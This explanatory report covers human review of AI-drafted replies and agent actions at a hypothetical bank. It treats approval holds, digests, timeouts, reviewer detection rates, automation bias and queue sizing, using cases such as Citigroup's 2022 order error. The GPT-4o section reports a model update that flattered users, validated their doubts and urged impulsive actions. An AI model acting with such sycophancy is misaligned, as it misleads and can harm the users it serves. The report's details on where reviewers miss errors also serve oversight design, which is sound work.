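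The check should also be placed next to the action it guards. OpenAI points out that its software runs a check on the final output only for the agent that produces that output, so the check would miss a refund that another agent had already paid.

### Keeping a hold through a restart

If the program keeps held replies only in working memory, a restart erases them and customers get no response. LangChain tells developers to store paused work in a permanent database when real users depend on it. Pan and Hou's gateway saves a "pending approval" state that remains until a person answers. Deadlines must also survive a restart. Temporal's software stores its timers in a database, so a 24-hour deadline still expires on time even if the program was down for part of the day.

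A restart can also repeat an action. Suppose the refund tool pays the $35 and the program crashes before recording the payment. After the restart, the program finds an approved refund with no record of payment and pays again. Phillip's remedy is to give each outside request a unique key, so that the refund system detects and ignores the repeat.

In LangChain, a developer can write a rule for which actions to pause. According to the documentation, the library runs this rule again when work resumes. If the rule no longer requires a pause, the library ignores the reviewer's decision and carries out the action, even if the reviewer rejected it. Suppose the bank holds refunds only outside office hours. The assistant proposes a refund at 8:50, and a reviewer rejects it at 9:05. The office has opened by then, so the rule no longer applies and the bank pays the refund. The rule must therefore depend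 only on facts that stay the same, such as the amount or the time of the original request.

Answering several requests together can also cause duplicates. If one answer is invalid, LangChain may carry out the others but still list them as pending, and a reviewer who answers them again will run those actions twice.

### Approving exactly what goes out

An approval should cover only the text and the payment that the reviewer read. In Phillip's sample code, a decision record includes the approver, the verdict, a comment and the time, but not the version of the document. A late approval of the first version could therefore be applied to its replacement. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* accepts a decision only if it includes the ID of the pending request. This stops an old answer from being applied to a new request, but it doesn't detect a change to the request's content.

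A digest does. It is a short code that a program computes from the content, and changing even one character produces a different code. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision from the makers of a website-management system, uses one as follows:

1. The program displays the pending actions and computes their digest.
2. The reviewer's decision carries that digest back.
3. The program claims the paused run, so that nobody else can decide on it, and loads the current version.
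4. It computes the digest again. If the two differ, nothing runs and the case returns to review.

Because TYPO3's earlier code compared the digests before claiming the run, a reviewer could approve an action they had never seen. If two reviewers had opened the same case, the first could approve it, and the assistant could carry on and stop again at a different action. The second reviewer's click would then approve that new action.

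*ZeroGate* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, adds a digital signature to the digest. The program that carries out the action can then check who issued the approval and whether anyone has altered it. Each approval is valid for one action. If the same request is sent twice, the system returns the original answer, and it refuses a different request that reuses the same identifier.

At the bank, the digest should cover the reply's text, the recipient, the refund amount and the account number. If it covered only the text, a fault could redirect the money without invalidating the approval. Even a complete digest cannot detect changes outside the proposal. For example, a colleague may have granted the same refund by phone while the case was waiting, so the refund tool needs to recheck the account just before paying.

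The software should log an approval before acting on it. AWS recommends recording who decided, what they decided on, when they received the request, when they answered and whether anyone escalated it. In TYPO3's earlier code, if the approval record failed to save, the system issued a warning and went ahead with the action, so it could delete data with no record of who had allowed it. Now the system doesn't make the change if it can't log the approval. A rejection counts even if logging fails, because discarding it would leave the unwanted action waiting for someone else to approve.

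### When nobody answers

Some requests for review will get no answer because the reviewer is ill or the queue is too long. The bank has to decide beforehand whether in those cases it will send the reply, discard it or send a safe holding message.

Most engineering tools block by default when no reviewer answers. Temporal's example agent cancels a risky action after five minutes without an answer. AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage*, which concerns software releases, treats seven days without an answer as a rejection. For AI agents, AWS recommends trying a second reviewer, then falling back to a safe option, usually blocking the action.

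If the bank sends held replies when time runs out, the hold only delays them, and the reviewer is on the loop. Replies would also go out unreviewed most often when reviewers were busiest. Under the earlier assumptions, a flagged reply has a 14% chance of being wrong and an error costs $200, so sending one unread costs $28 on average. Doing so makes sense only if further delay would cost more. Blocking a reply also has a cost, because the customer still needs an answer.

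| Held output | Default when time runs out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Don't pay; send a holding message | The bank may never recover a wrong payment, but can make a late one good |
| Answer about fees | Send a holding message | The customer may act on a wrong figure |
| Unrequested tip about savings accounts | Discard | Nobody is waiting for it |
| Help for a customer whose card has just failed at a shop | Send | The answer will soon be useless, and the customer will quickly notice a mistake |

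A customer who reports a stolen card should immediately receive a fixed message with the number for blocking it, without waiting for a deadline. Meanwhile, a person should deal with the rest.

Staff should write the holding messages in advance, because messages written by the model would themselves need review. A message should say that the bank has received the question and when a person will answer. The case must then go to someone who can answer by that time.

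The deadline a company sets may be much shorter than the actual wait. Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online* describes emails that a moderator must approve before delivery. A request expires after two days, but the program that processes expired requests runs only every seven days, so the sender may wait up to nine days to learn that the message never arrived. In Phillip's sample settings, the approver has 24 hours and a backup then has another 24, so the automatic rejection comes after two days. The first reminder is set for 24 hours, just when the approver's time runs out. The bank should add up these stages before it tells a customer when to expect an answer.

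### Citigroup's share order of May 2022

A mistaken order at Citigroup, which involved ordinary trading software, shows how differently a block, a warning and an unanswered alert can work. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London broker wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in British financial markets.

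The trader looked at only one of the fields that normally display the total value. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of the index price. The screen displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

The software had hard blocks, which stopped an order and which no individual trader could override, and soft blocks, which were warnings the trader could dismiss. The order set off 711 alerts in one window, which displayed 18 lines at a time. The PRA counts 65 hard blocks among them. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without scrolling down. One of the warnings was for baskets worth more than $100 million, but it gave no amount because of the missing data. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

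| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended by automatic controls after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The warnings stopped none of the order, and the hard blocks stopped more than half of its value. The blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares, so orders below those limits could add up to any total. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit on the whole basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion at the time of the incident. The FCA concludes that such a limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. The bank needs limits on both individual refunds and their total. A $500 limit per refund would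 not stop 300 wrong refunds of $100 each, but an hourly limit on the total would.

The team responsible for monitoring the sales was on leave and had handed over to another desk, which didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The trader noticed an unexpected loss of balance in the firm's positions at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. A further team, whose software filtered out most of its alerts, sent an email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The lack of response did little harm where the software had suspended an order, because selling had stopped, but the other 42 orders stayed open for sale while nobody acted on the alerts.

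One control suspended a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The weakened control suspended only eight orders on the day. A temporary change to a threshold should have an end date.

The mistake cost Citigroup $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. Within eleven days Citigroup had cut the limit per stock to $250 million, returned the price control to 5% and introduced the $4 billion basket limit. But a hard limit has to be higher than the largest legitimate order, so it catches only enormous mistakes. A $3.9 billion basket would still pass the new limit, even though it would be 67 times the size the trader intended. A firm can hold orders that are unusual but possibly legitimate until a second person releases them.

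### Who may stop what

The trader who made the mistake could also dismiss the warnings about it. In Pan and Hou's system, the part that proposes an action can't approve it when the task requires review, and can't decide on its own that a task has become less risky. A similar rule should limit how people can change the hold's settings. Huang and Zhou note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission levels, from asking about every dangerous action to asking about none. A reviewer with a long queue shouldn't be able to turn off all the checks by choosing the level that never asks.

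Stopping a reply should be easier than releasing it. A reviewer can reject a single reply without anyone's permission, because the worst result is a false stop, which the bank assumes costs $20.

The reviewer should also be able to hold a batch of similar replies. Suppose 60 replies an hour quote the fee table and ten of them give the old overdraft fee. If the reviewer must first spend half an hour finding a supervisor, five more wrong replies go out, at a cost of $1,000. Holding all the replies immediately would delay 25 correct ones by half an hour, which surely costs less. The software can find such a batch only if it has stored which documents, prompt and model version produced each reply. The hold must also catch new replies as well as those already waiting.

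Standard tools may not keep a rejection in force for later customers. OpenAI's software kit for agents lets a person reject every further use of a tool, but only until the current run ends. If each customer's message starts a new run, the rejection doesn't protect the next customer.

The same kit also offers the opposite option of approving every further use of a tool during a run, which calls for much more caution. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations if they cover one specific command or resource and someone can revoke them. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type, because nobody would then review them.

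Stopping the whole assistant is different because on a normal day it would hold up 980 good replies an hour, and some of those customers may have urgent problems. It makes sense to have a second person approve the stop, especially if switching off only the faulty component would be enough. But if a bad update made half of all replies wrong and the second person took 15 minutes to respond, 125 wrong replies would go out in the meantime.

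Longer approval chains lengthen the wait. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online* describes a chain in which a message goes to one moderator after another, and each step has its own expiry period. Two moderators can therefore take almost four days without missing a deadline. Every moderator must approve the message before it is delivered, and any one of them can reject it. AWS offers an approval step that waits until a set number of people have agreed, with a default limit of seven days. A wait that long may be acceptable for releasing something risky, but it would be far too long for an emergency stop.

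The bank could let any reviewer stop the whole assistant for 15 minutes and require a second person to approve any extension. This limits the damage from a mistaken stop without making the first reviewer wait. Ending a stop early should also take two people, since someone who wants the service back may be under pressure to overlook the fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also hold an entire model version before release, a decision that affects every conversation that follows. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

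Before release, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had experts talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The automatic test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

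OpenAI gave the favourable figures more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user data were a poor check on this fault because people may well prefer a model that agrees with them. The update's training had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which OpenAI believes helped to cause the problem. The experts were therefore the only check that didn't depend on users' approval, a weakness the trial shared with the training.

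OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. So some users had the update for four or five days. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them would have used the faulty version.

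OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Previously, its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for faults such as hallucination and deception more to track progress. OpenAI now says it will treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is an expert's judgement and the user figures look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and try some new versions first with volunteers who want to give feedback.

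In Citigroup's terms, the experts' doubts had been a soft warning, and under the new rules they can become a hard block. It is hard to tell how many good updates this would also stop. Experts may often feel that a new version is slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't report how often they had such doubts about updates that turned out well. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether a tester can block a launch or only advise the people who decide. The trial with volunteers is useful in doubtful cases because it can provide evidence for or against a vague impression while most users keep the old version.

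## What reviewers catch and what helps them

Holding a reply protects the customer only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with it. The bank assumes that reviewers notice errors 60% of the time. In published tests, the rate ranges from about 20% to over 80%, depending on the reviewer and the kind of error.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

The test closest to the bank's situation comes from medicine, where a language model drafts replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. Biro and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025), recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, and the researchers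 checked whether those errors remained in the replies the physicians submitted in the simulation.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

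Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed two thirds of them, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited it and still left the error in. Afterwards, 75% agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy.

Only five of the 20 physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, and with a sample this small, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. No real patient was waiting, so the physicians may have read less carefully than usual. But 22% of the drafts were wrong, far more than in normal work, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

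If the bank's reviewers also caught only a third of errors, they would stop 47 of the 140 errors in the flagged queue instead of 84. Reviewing that queue would still bring a net gain of about $6,300 a day, down from $13,800. The threshold for holding a reply would rise from 2.5% to 4.5%, because each review would prevent less harm.

Some evidence from clinical notes is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. When errors are that common, reviewers can hardly doubt that the notes need checking. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed the error, but the least experienced one left it in.

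Reviewers find omissions harder to notice than errors, because there is no wrong sentence to catch. The emergency department drafts contained six omissions, but physicians who wrote the same notes by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 cases. A reviewer who approves a draft with an omission might therefore have made the same omission when writing the note by hand.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared 132 drafts clinicians used with 1,438 they discarded. Error-detecting software found fewer errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) than in the discarded ones (0.69). A few subtle errors were more common in the used drafts. One was failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, but the difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts.

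### How much editing a draft needs

Reviewers also spend time changing drafts that contain no error. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural hospital system linked to Dartmouth College. They trained models on 144,000 of these conversations and ran their tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages. Software compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and estimated what the clinician would have to add or delete.

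In the best model's drafts, 20% of the content matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 43% of that reply. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as 26% less editing. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24. Much of the editing therefore reflects differences between clinicians. The bank can't use the number of edits to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, because a reviewer may rewrite the greeting and leave the wrong fee.

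The drafts also differed from clinicians' replies in purpose. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, while small models without special training or instructions did so in 2%. These models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with the clinicians' 34%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, and a physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who looks only for false statements would approve the draft. The bank's reviewers also need to check whether the assistant should have asked the customer a question before answering.

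Dartmouth also reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafted replies than writing their own. The study did not time anyone, and the hospital did not use the models for live messages. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, guesses that drafts help substantially only if physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

New York University researchers found that clinicians who used AI drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A reply therefore took nearly five minutes with or without a draft, about as long as the bank allows for a review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all the ones they used and did not consistently save time.

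### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer may miss an error because they trust the machine or because the case is hard. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how well reviewers do without the faulty advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

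Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The second group's averages include three cases in which the advice was sound. If that group did as well as the first on those three, it was right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. The physicians did worse with faulty advice despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether training helped.

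Half the recommendations in that trial were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports results for an AI with an error rate close to the bank's. Pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without the AI, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in only 26 of those 120 and gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 93.

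In 81 of the 93 readings, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the result shows less automation bias than it seems to. In the other 12, the pathologist switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses had been right without AI, so the pathologists abandoned at least 31% of their correct answers. At the bank, some reviewers will defer to a wrong draft when they know better, and some errors will occur in the cases that reviewers also find difficult. Overall, the AI did far more good than harm, since 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with its help.

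Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

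In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' emissions tables, with the table shown on the same screen. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for which emissions to count.

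| Reviewers and task | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that reviewers got right |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, replies to patients | 22% | about 33% |
| AI-trained physicians, diagnoses | 50% | about 62% (inferred) |
| Radiologists, mammograms | 30% | 20–46%, by experience |
| Pathologists, lung tissue | 2.3% | 22% |
| Online workers, emissions figures | 40% or 70%, by group | 31–82%, by kind of error |

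The bank's assumed 60% is therefore optimistic for errors that take expertise to recognise, but reasonable or even low for errors a reviewer can find by comparing two numbers. Some critics conclude from such results that companies should stop having people approve AI outputs.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The physicians in Pakistan were experts doing a familiar task and still followed wrong advice, but their patients were fictitious, so no real patient was at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for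 the outcome.

Whether reviewers catch an error can also depend on its direction. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade, attributed to either a colleague or an AI. Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both cases, but they corrected overly harsh ones less often when they believed an AI had given them. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people see strictness in a machine as a sign of competence. If bank reviewers do the same, they will be more likely to miss a wrongly refused refund than a wrongly granted one. The bank should therefore check refusals separately, especially because its refund tool creates a decision point only when money goes out.

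### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and driving scenes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in at most 10% of images.

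The usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare is that they stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. An early challenge to the original finding was that people get used to answering "nothing there" and press the button too fast, but correct themselves if they get the chance. The bank could easily hold each approved reply for a minute so that reviewers can take back an approval.

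Whether reviewers catch an error depends on how common that kind of error is, as well as on how common errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A bank reviewer who sees wrong fees every day may become good at spotting them but miss the one reply a week that reveals another customer's balance.

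At the bank, 14% of flagged replies are wrong, compared with 2% of all replies. The earlier comparison of selective and full review used a 60% detection rate for both, which is probably too high for full review. Selective review stops 84 errors a day, and full review would have to catch 42% of the 200 daily errors to match that.

Wolfe's two miss rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors full review would stop. If the odds of a miss rise steadily as the odds of an error fall, with both on a logarithmic scale, the odds of a miss are about 2.2 times as high at a 2% error rate as at 14%. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors in the flagged queue would then catch about 41% when reading everything. Full review would therefore stop about 81 errors a day for $30,000, while selective review would stop 84 for $3,000. The exact figures mean little because spotting a target in an image is very different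 from reading a bank reply, but reading ten times as many replies may not stop any more errors.

The same effect would distort the daily sample of unflagged replies, of which only 0.67% are wrong. By the same estimate, reviewers would catch about 31% of those errors. Over 20 days, they would find 12 of the 40 errors in the sample, instead of the 24 they would find at a 60% detection rate. If the bank still assumed the 60% rate, it would estimate that 0.33% of unflagged replies were wrong, half the true share. The bank therefore needs to measure reviewers' detection rate in this sample separately.

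### Aids that researchers have tested

An aid to reviewers is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. In the flagged queue, each extra percentage point of detection prevents 28 cents of loss per review (14% × 1% × $200). A minute of a reviewer's time costs 75 cents, so an aid that adds a minute to each review must raise the detection rate by about 2.7 points to break even.

If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, a company can **plant known errors** among the outputs they check. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in four experiments. In the first, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays known to contain a T, and pointing it out after each answer, helped students find more of the unplanted Ts. In two later experiments, detection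 of unplanted targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms did not increase, although they had in an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group that used bursts of frequent targets.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but all the planted targets were one letter, they became no better at finding the other. The bank would therefore have to plant every kind of error it worries about, including omissions and wrongful refusals. Feedback was not essential, but Becker and colleagues recommend it because it shows people the targets they missed.

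Airports already use a similar system, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have found one. Airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, according to research that Becker and colleagues cite. They note that the performance data are classified, so it is hard to tell how well operators have tuned the system.

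At the first experiment's ratio, the bank would plant 200 errors among its 1,000 flagged replies, at a cost of $600 a day. If detection rose by seven points, roughly the students' gain, reviewers would stop about ten more real errors, worth $2,000. The bank could also measure its detection rate instead of guessing it. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted drafts should be copies of past errors, so that reviewers can't recognise them by their style. The gateway must discard them even if a reviewer approves them.

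**Ratings from other models.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in the advice. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. At the bank, other models might also read the same old fee table and show a green light, which could make the reviewer less careful than having no light.

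**The model's own explanations** have a poor record of helping reviewers. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians working with a systematically biased model were right 61.7% of the time without explanations of its predictions and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

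**Second readers.** Wolfe's group found that having two people search together did not solve the problem of rare targets, but Becker and colleagues cite another experiment in which double reading reduced it. Suppose a second reviewer at the bank reads the 916 flagged replies that the first let through, which still contain 56 errors. This costs about $2,750, so the second reviewer must catch at least a quarter of the errors to justify it. Catching 60% would easily be enough. But the remaining errors are likely to be the difficult ones, and a colleague with the same training may miss them too. A second reader from the department that sets the fees would be a better choice than another member of the review team.

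A reviewer should be able to reject a draft with one click and leave the new reply to a colleague. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The bank should still avoid such a requirement, because it assumes that a missed error costs $200 and a false stop only $20.

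*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers told them it came from a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee". People who were told it came from the AI "employee" found fewer errors and were more inclined to blame the AI for a mistake. The article doesn't give the size of the difference, but it is easy to give the assistant a plain label, such as "drafting software", on the review screen.

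### Aids to treat as advice

Other measures are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from studies of related questions. The bank should test them on part of its queue, using planted errors to measure their effect, before relying on them.

The Amazon guidance mentioned earlier recommends showing reviewers the sources behind a proposed action. The emissions experiment gives this some support, because participants had the original table and caught most of the errors that a comparison could reveal. But every participant had the table, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. The bank's reviewers should see the relevant line of the fee table next to the draft, so they don't have to open a 40-page document. They also need the table's date and the fee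 currently in the accounting system, because a draft with the old fee would match the old table.

A reviewer could also form a judgement before seeing the draft. The radiologists and pathologists often had the right answer when they worked without the AI's wrong suggestion, so a reviewer's own judgement is worth protecting. The reviewer could read the customer's message and note one fact, such as the refund they would grant. Writing a whole reply would defeat the purpose of the assistant. If noting one fact takes 30 seconds, it has to raise detection by only 1.3 points to be worth the time. The software can then flag any difference between the reviewer's figure and the draft's.

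Shorter shifts might help if attention drifts, as Dewis and colleagues' explanation suggests. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared healthy patients less often in the late morning than in the early morning. Given that result, the bank's ten-hour review day looks far too long. Reviewers could spend half of it answering rejected cases by hand, which someone has to do anyway. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted targets to notice when a person's performance drops and they need a break. The bank could use those measurements to set the length of a shift.

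Finally, the bank should not pay reviewers per reply, because the fastest way to process a draft is to approve it unread. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors after adjustment for age, attitudes and other differences, but they also rejected more correct figures. Rewarding accuracy does not always help. Beck and colleagues offered a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% and saw no improvement, perhaps because the bonus was small and few people expected to win it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity still had more influence than reward. The bank could pay extra for finding rare and serious planted errors, but it would also have to deduct pay for false stops, or reviewers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

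## Review at scale and the case for doing less of it

Reviewers can protect customers only from the replies they have time to read. The bank holds 1,000 replies a day, an average of 100 an hour, and a reviewer who spends four minutes on each can read 15 an hour. Seven reviewers could just keep up, but the bank should hire eight.

### Why seven reviewers are too few

If 120 replies arrive each hour, eight reviewers are busy 83% of the time and seven are busy 95% of the time. The eighth reviewer matters because replies arrive in bursts. Suppose a burst leaves 20 replies waiting. Eight reviewers can handle 24 more an hour than usually arrive, so they catch up in about 50 minutes. Seven can handle only six more, so they need over three hours, and another burst may well come before they finish.

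A formula that A. K. Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges gives the average wait before a review starts:

average wait = chance that all reviewers are busy / spare reviews per hour

With eight reviewers, a new reply has a 53% chance of arriving when all of them are busy. Dividing that chance by the spare capacity of 20 replies an hour gives an average wait of 1.6 minutes. With seven reviewers, the chance rises to 86% and the spare capacity falls to five replies an hour, so the average wait rises to ten minutes. The formula assumes that replies arrive independently and that some reviews take much longer than others. All the figures in the table are calculated from the bank's assumed numbers.

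| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 83% | 1.6 minutes |
| 9 | 74% | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 13 seconds |

The eighth reviewer costs $450 a day and saves customers about 145 hours of waiting in total, at roughly $3 per hour. The ninth costs the same but saves only about 18 hours.

Little's law connects the wait with the length of the queue. The average number of items in a system, N, equals the rate r at which they arrive multiplied by the average time T that each one stays:

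N = r·T

With eight reviewers, a held reply stays 5.6 minutes, including the review itself, so about nine replies are waiting or under review at any time. This relationship, known as Little's law, holds however unevenly replies arrive, as long as the queue does not keep growing. If a manager sees an average of 50 replies at this stage with the same arrival rate, each one is taking about half an hour.

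Idle time also raises the cost of a review from the earlier $3 to $3.60, because eight reviewers cost $3,600 a day and read 1,000 replies. This raises the threshold for holding a reply from 2.5% to 3%.

Reviewing all 10,000 replies would take 80 people at the same 83% load. A team of that size could safely run at a higher load, because bursts of replies cause less delay when many people share them. Seventy reviewers, costing $31,500 a day, would be busy 95% of the time and still keep the average wait under a minute.

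The eight reviewers cover only the flagged replies. If the bank also wants to require approval for 300 refunds, plant 200 errors in the queue and sample 300 unflagged replies each day, the total is 1,800 reviews, the most that twelve reviewers can do. This is workable because customers have already received the sampled replies, so those reviews can wait. The urgent work takes up 83% of the reviewers' time, and they can review the sample in the remaining time.

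### When a fault doubles the queue

Erlang's formula no longer applies when replies are suspect for the same reason. Suppose a bad update to the drafting model raises the number of held replies from 100 to 200 an hour. Eight reviewers still handle 120 an hour, so the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After three hours, 240 customers are waiting, and the next held reply will wait two hours for review.

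The delay continues after the model is repaired. Once arrivals fall back to 100 an hour, the reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 20 replies an hour, so clearing it takes twelve hours, longer than their working day. They could keep up during the fault by spending 2.4 minutes on each reply instead of four, but they would then have less time to catch errors when the drafts were at their worst.

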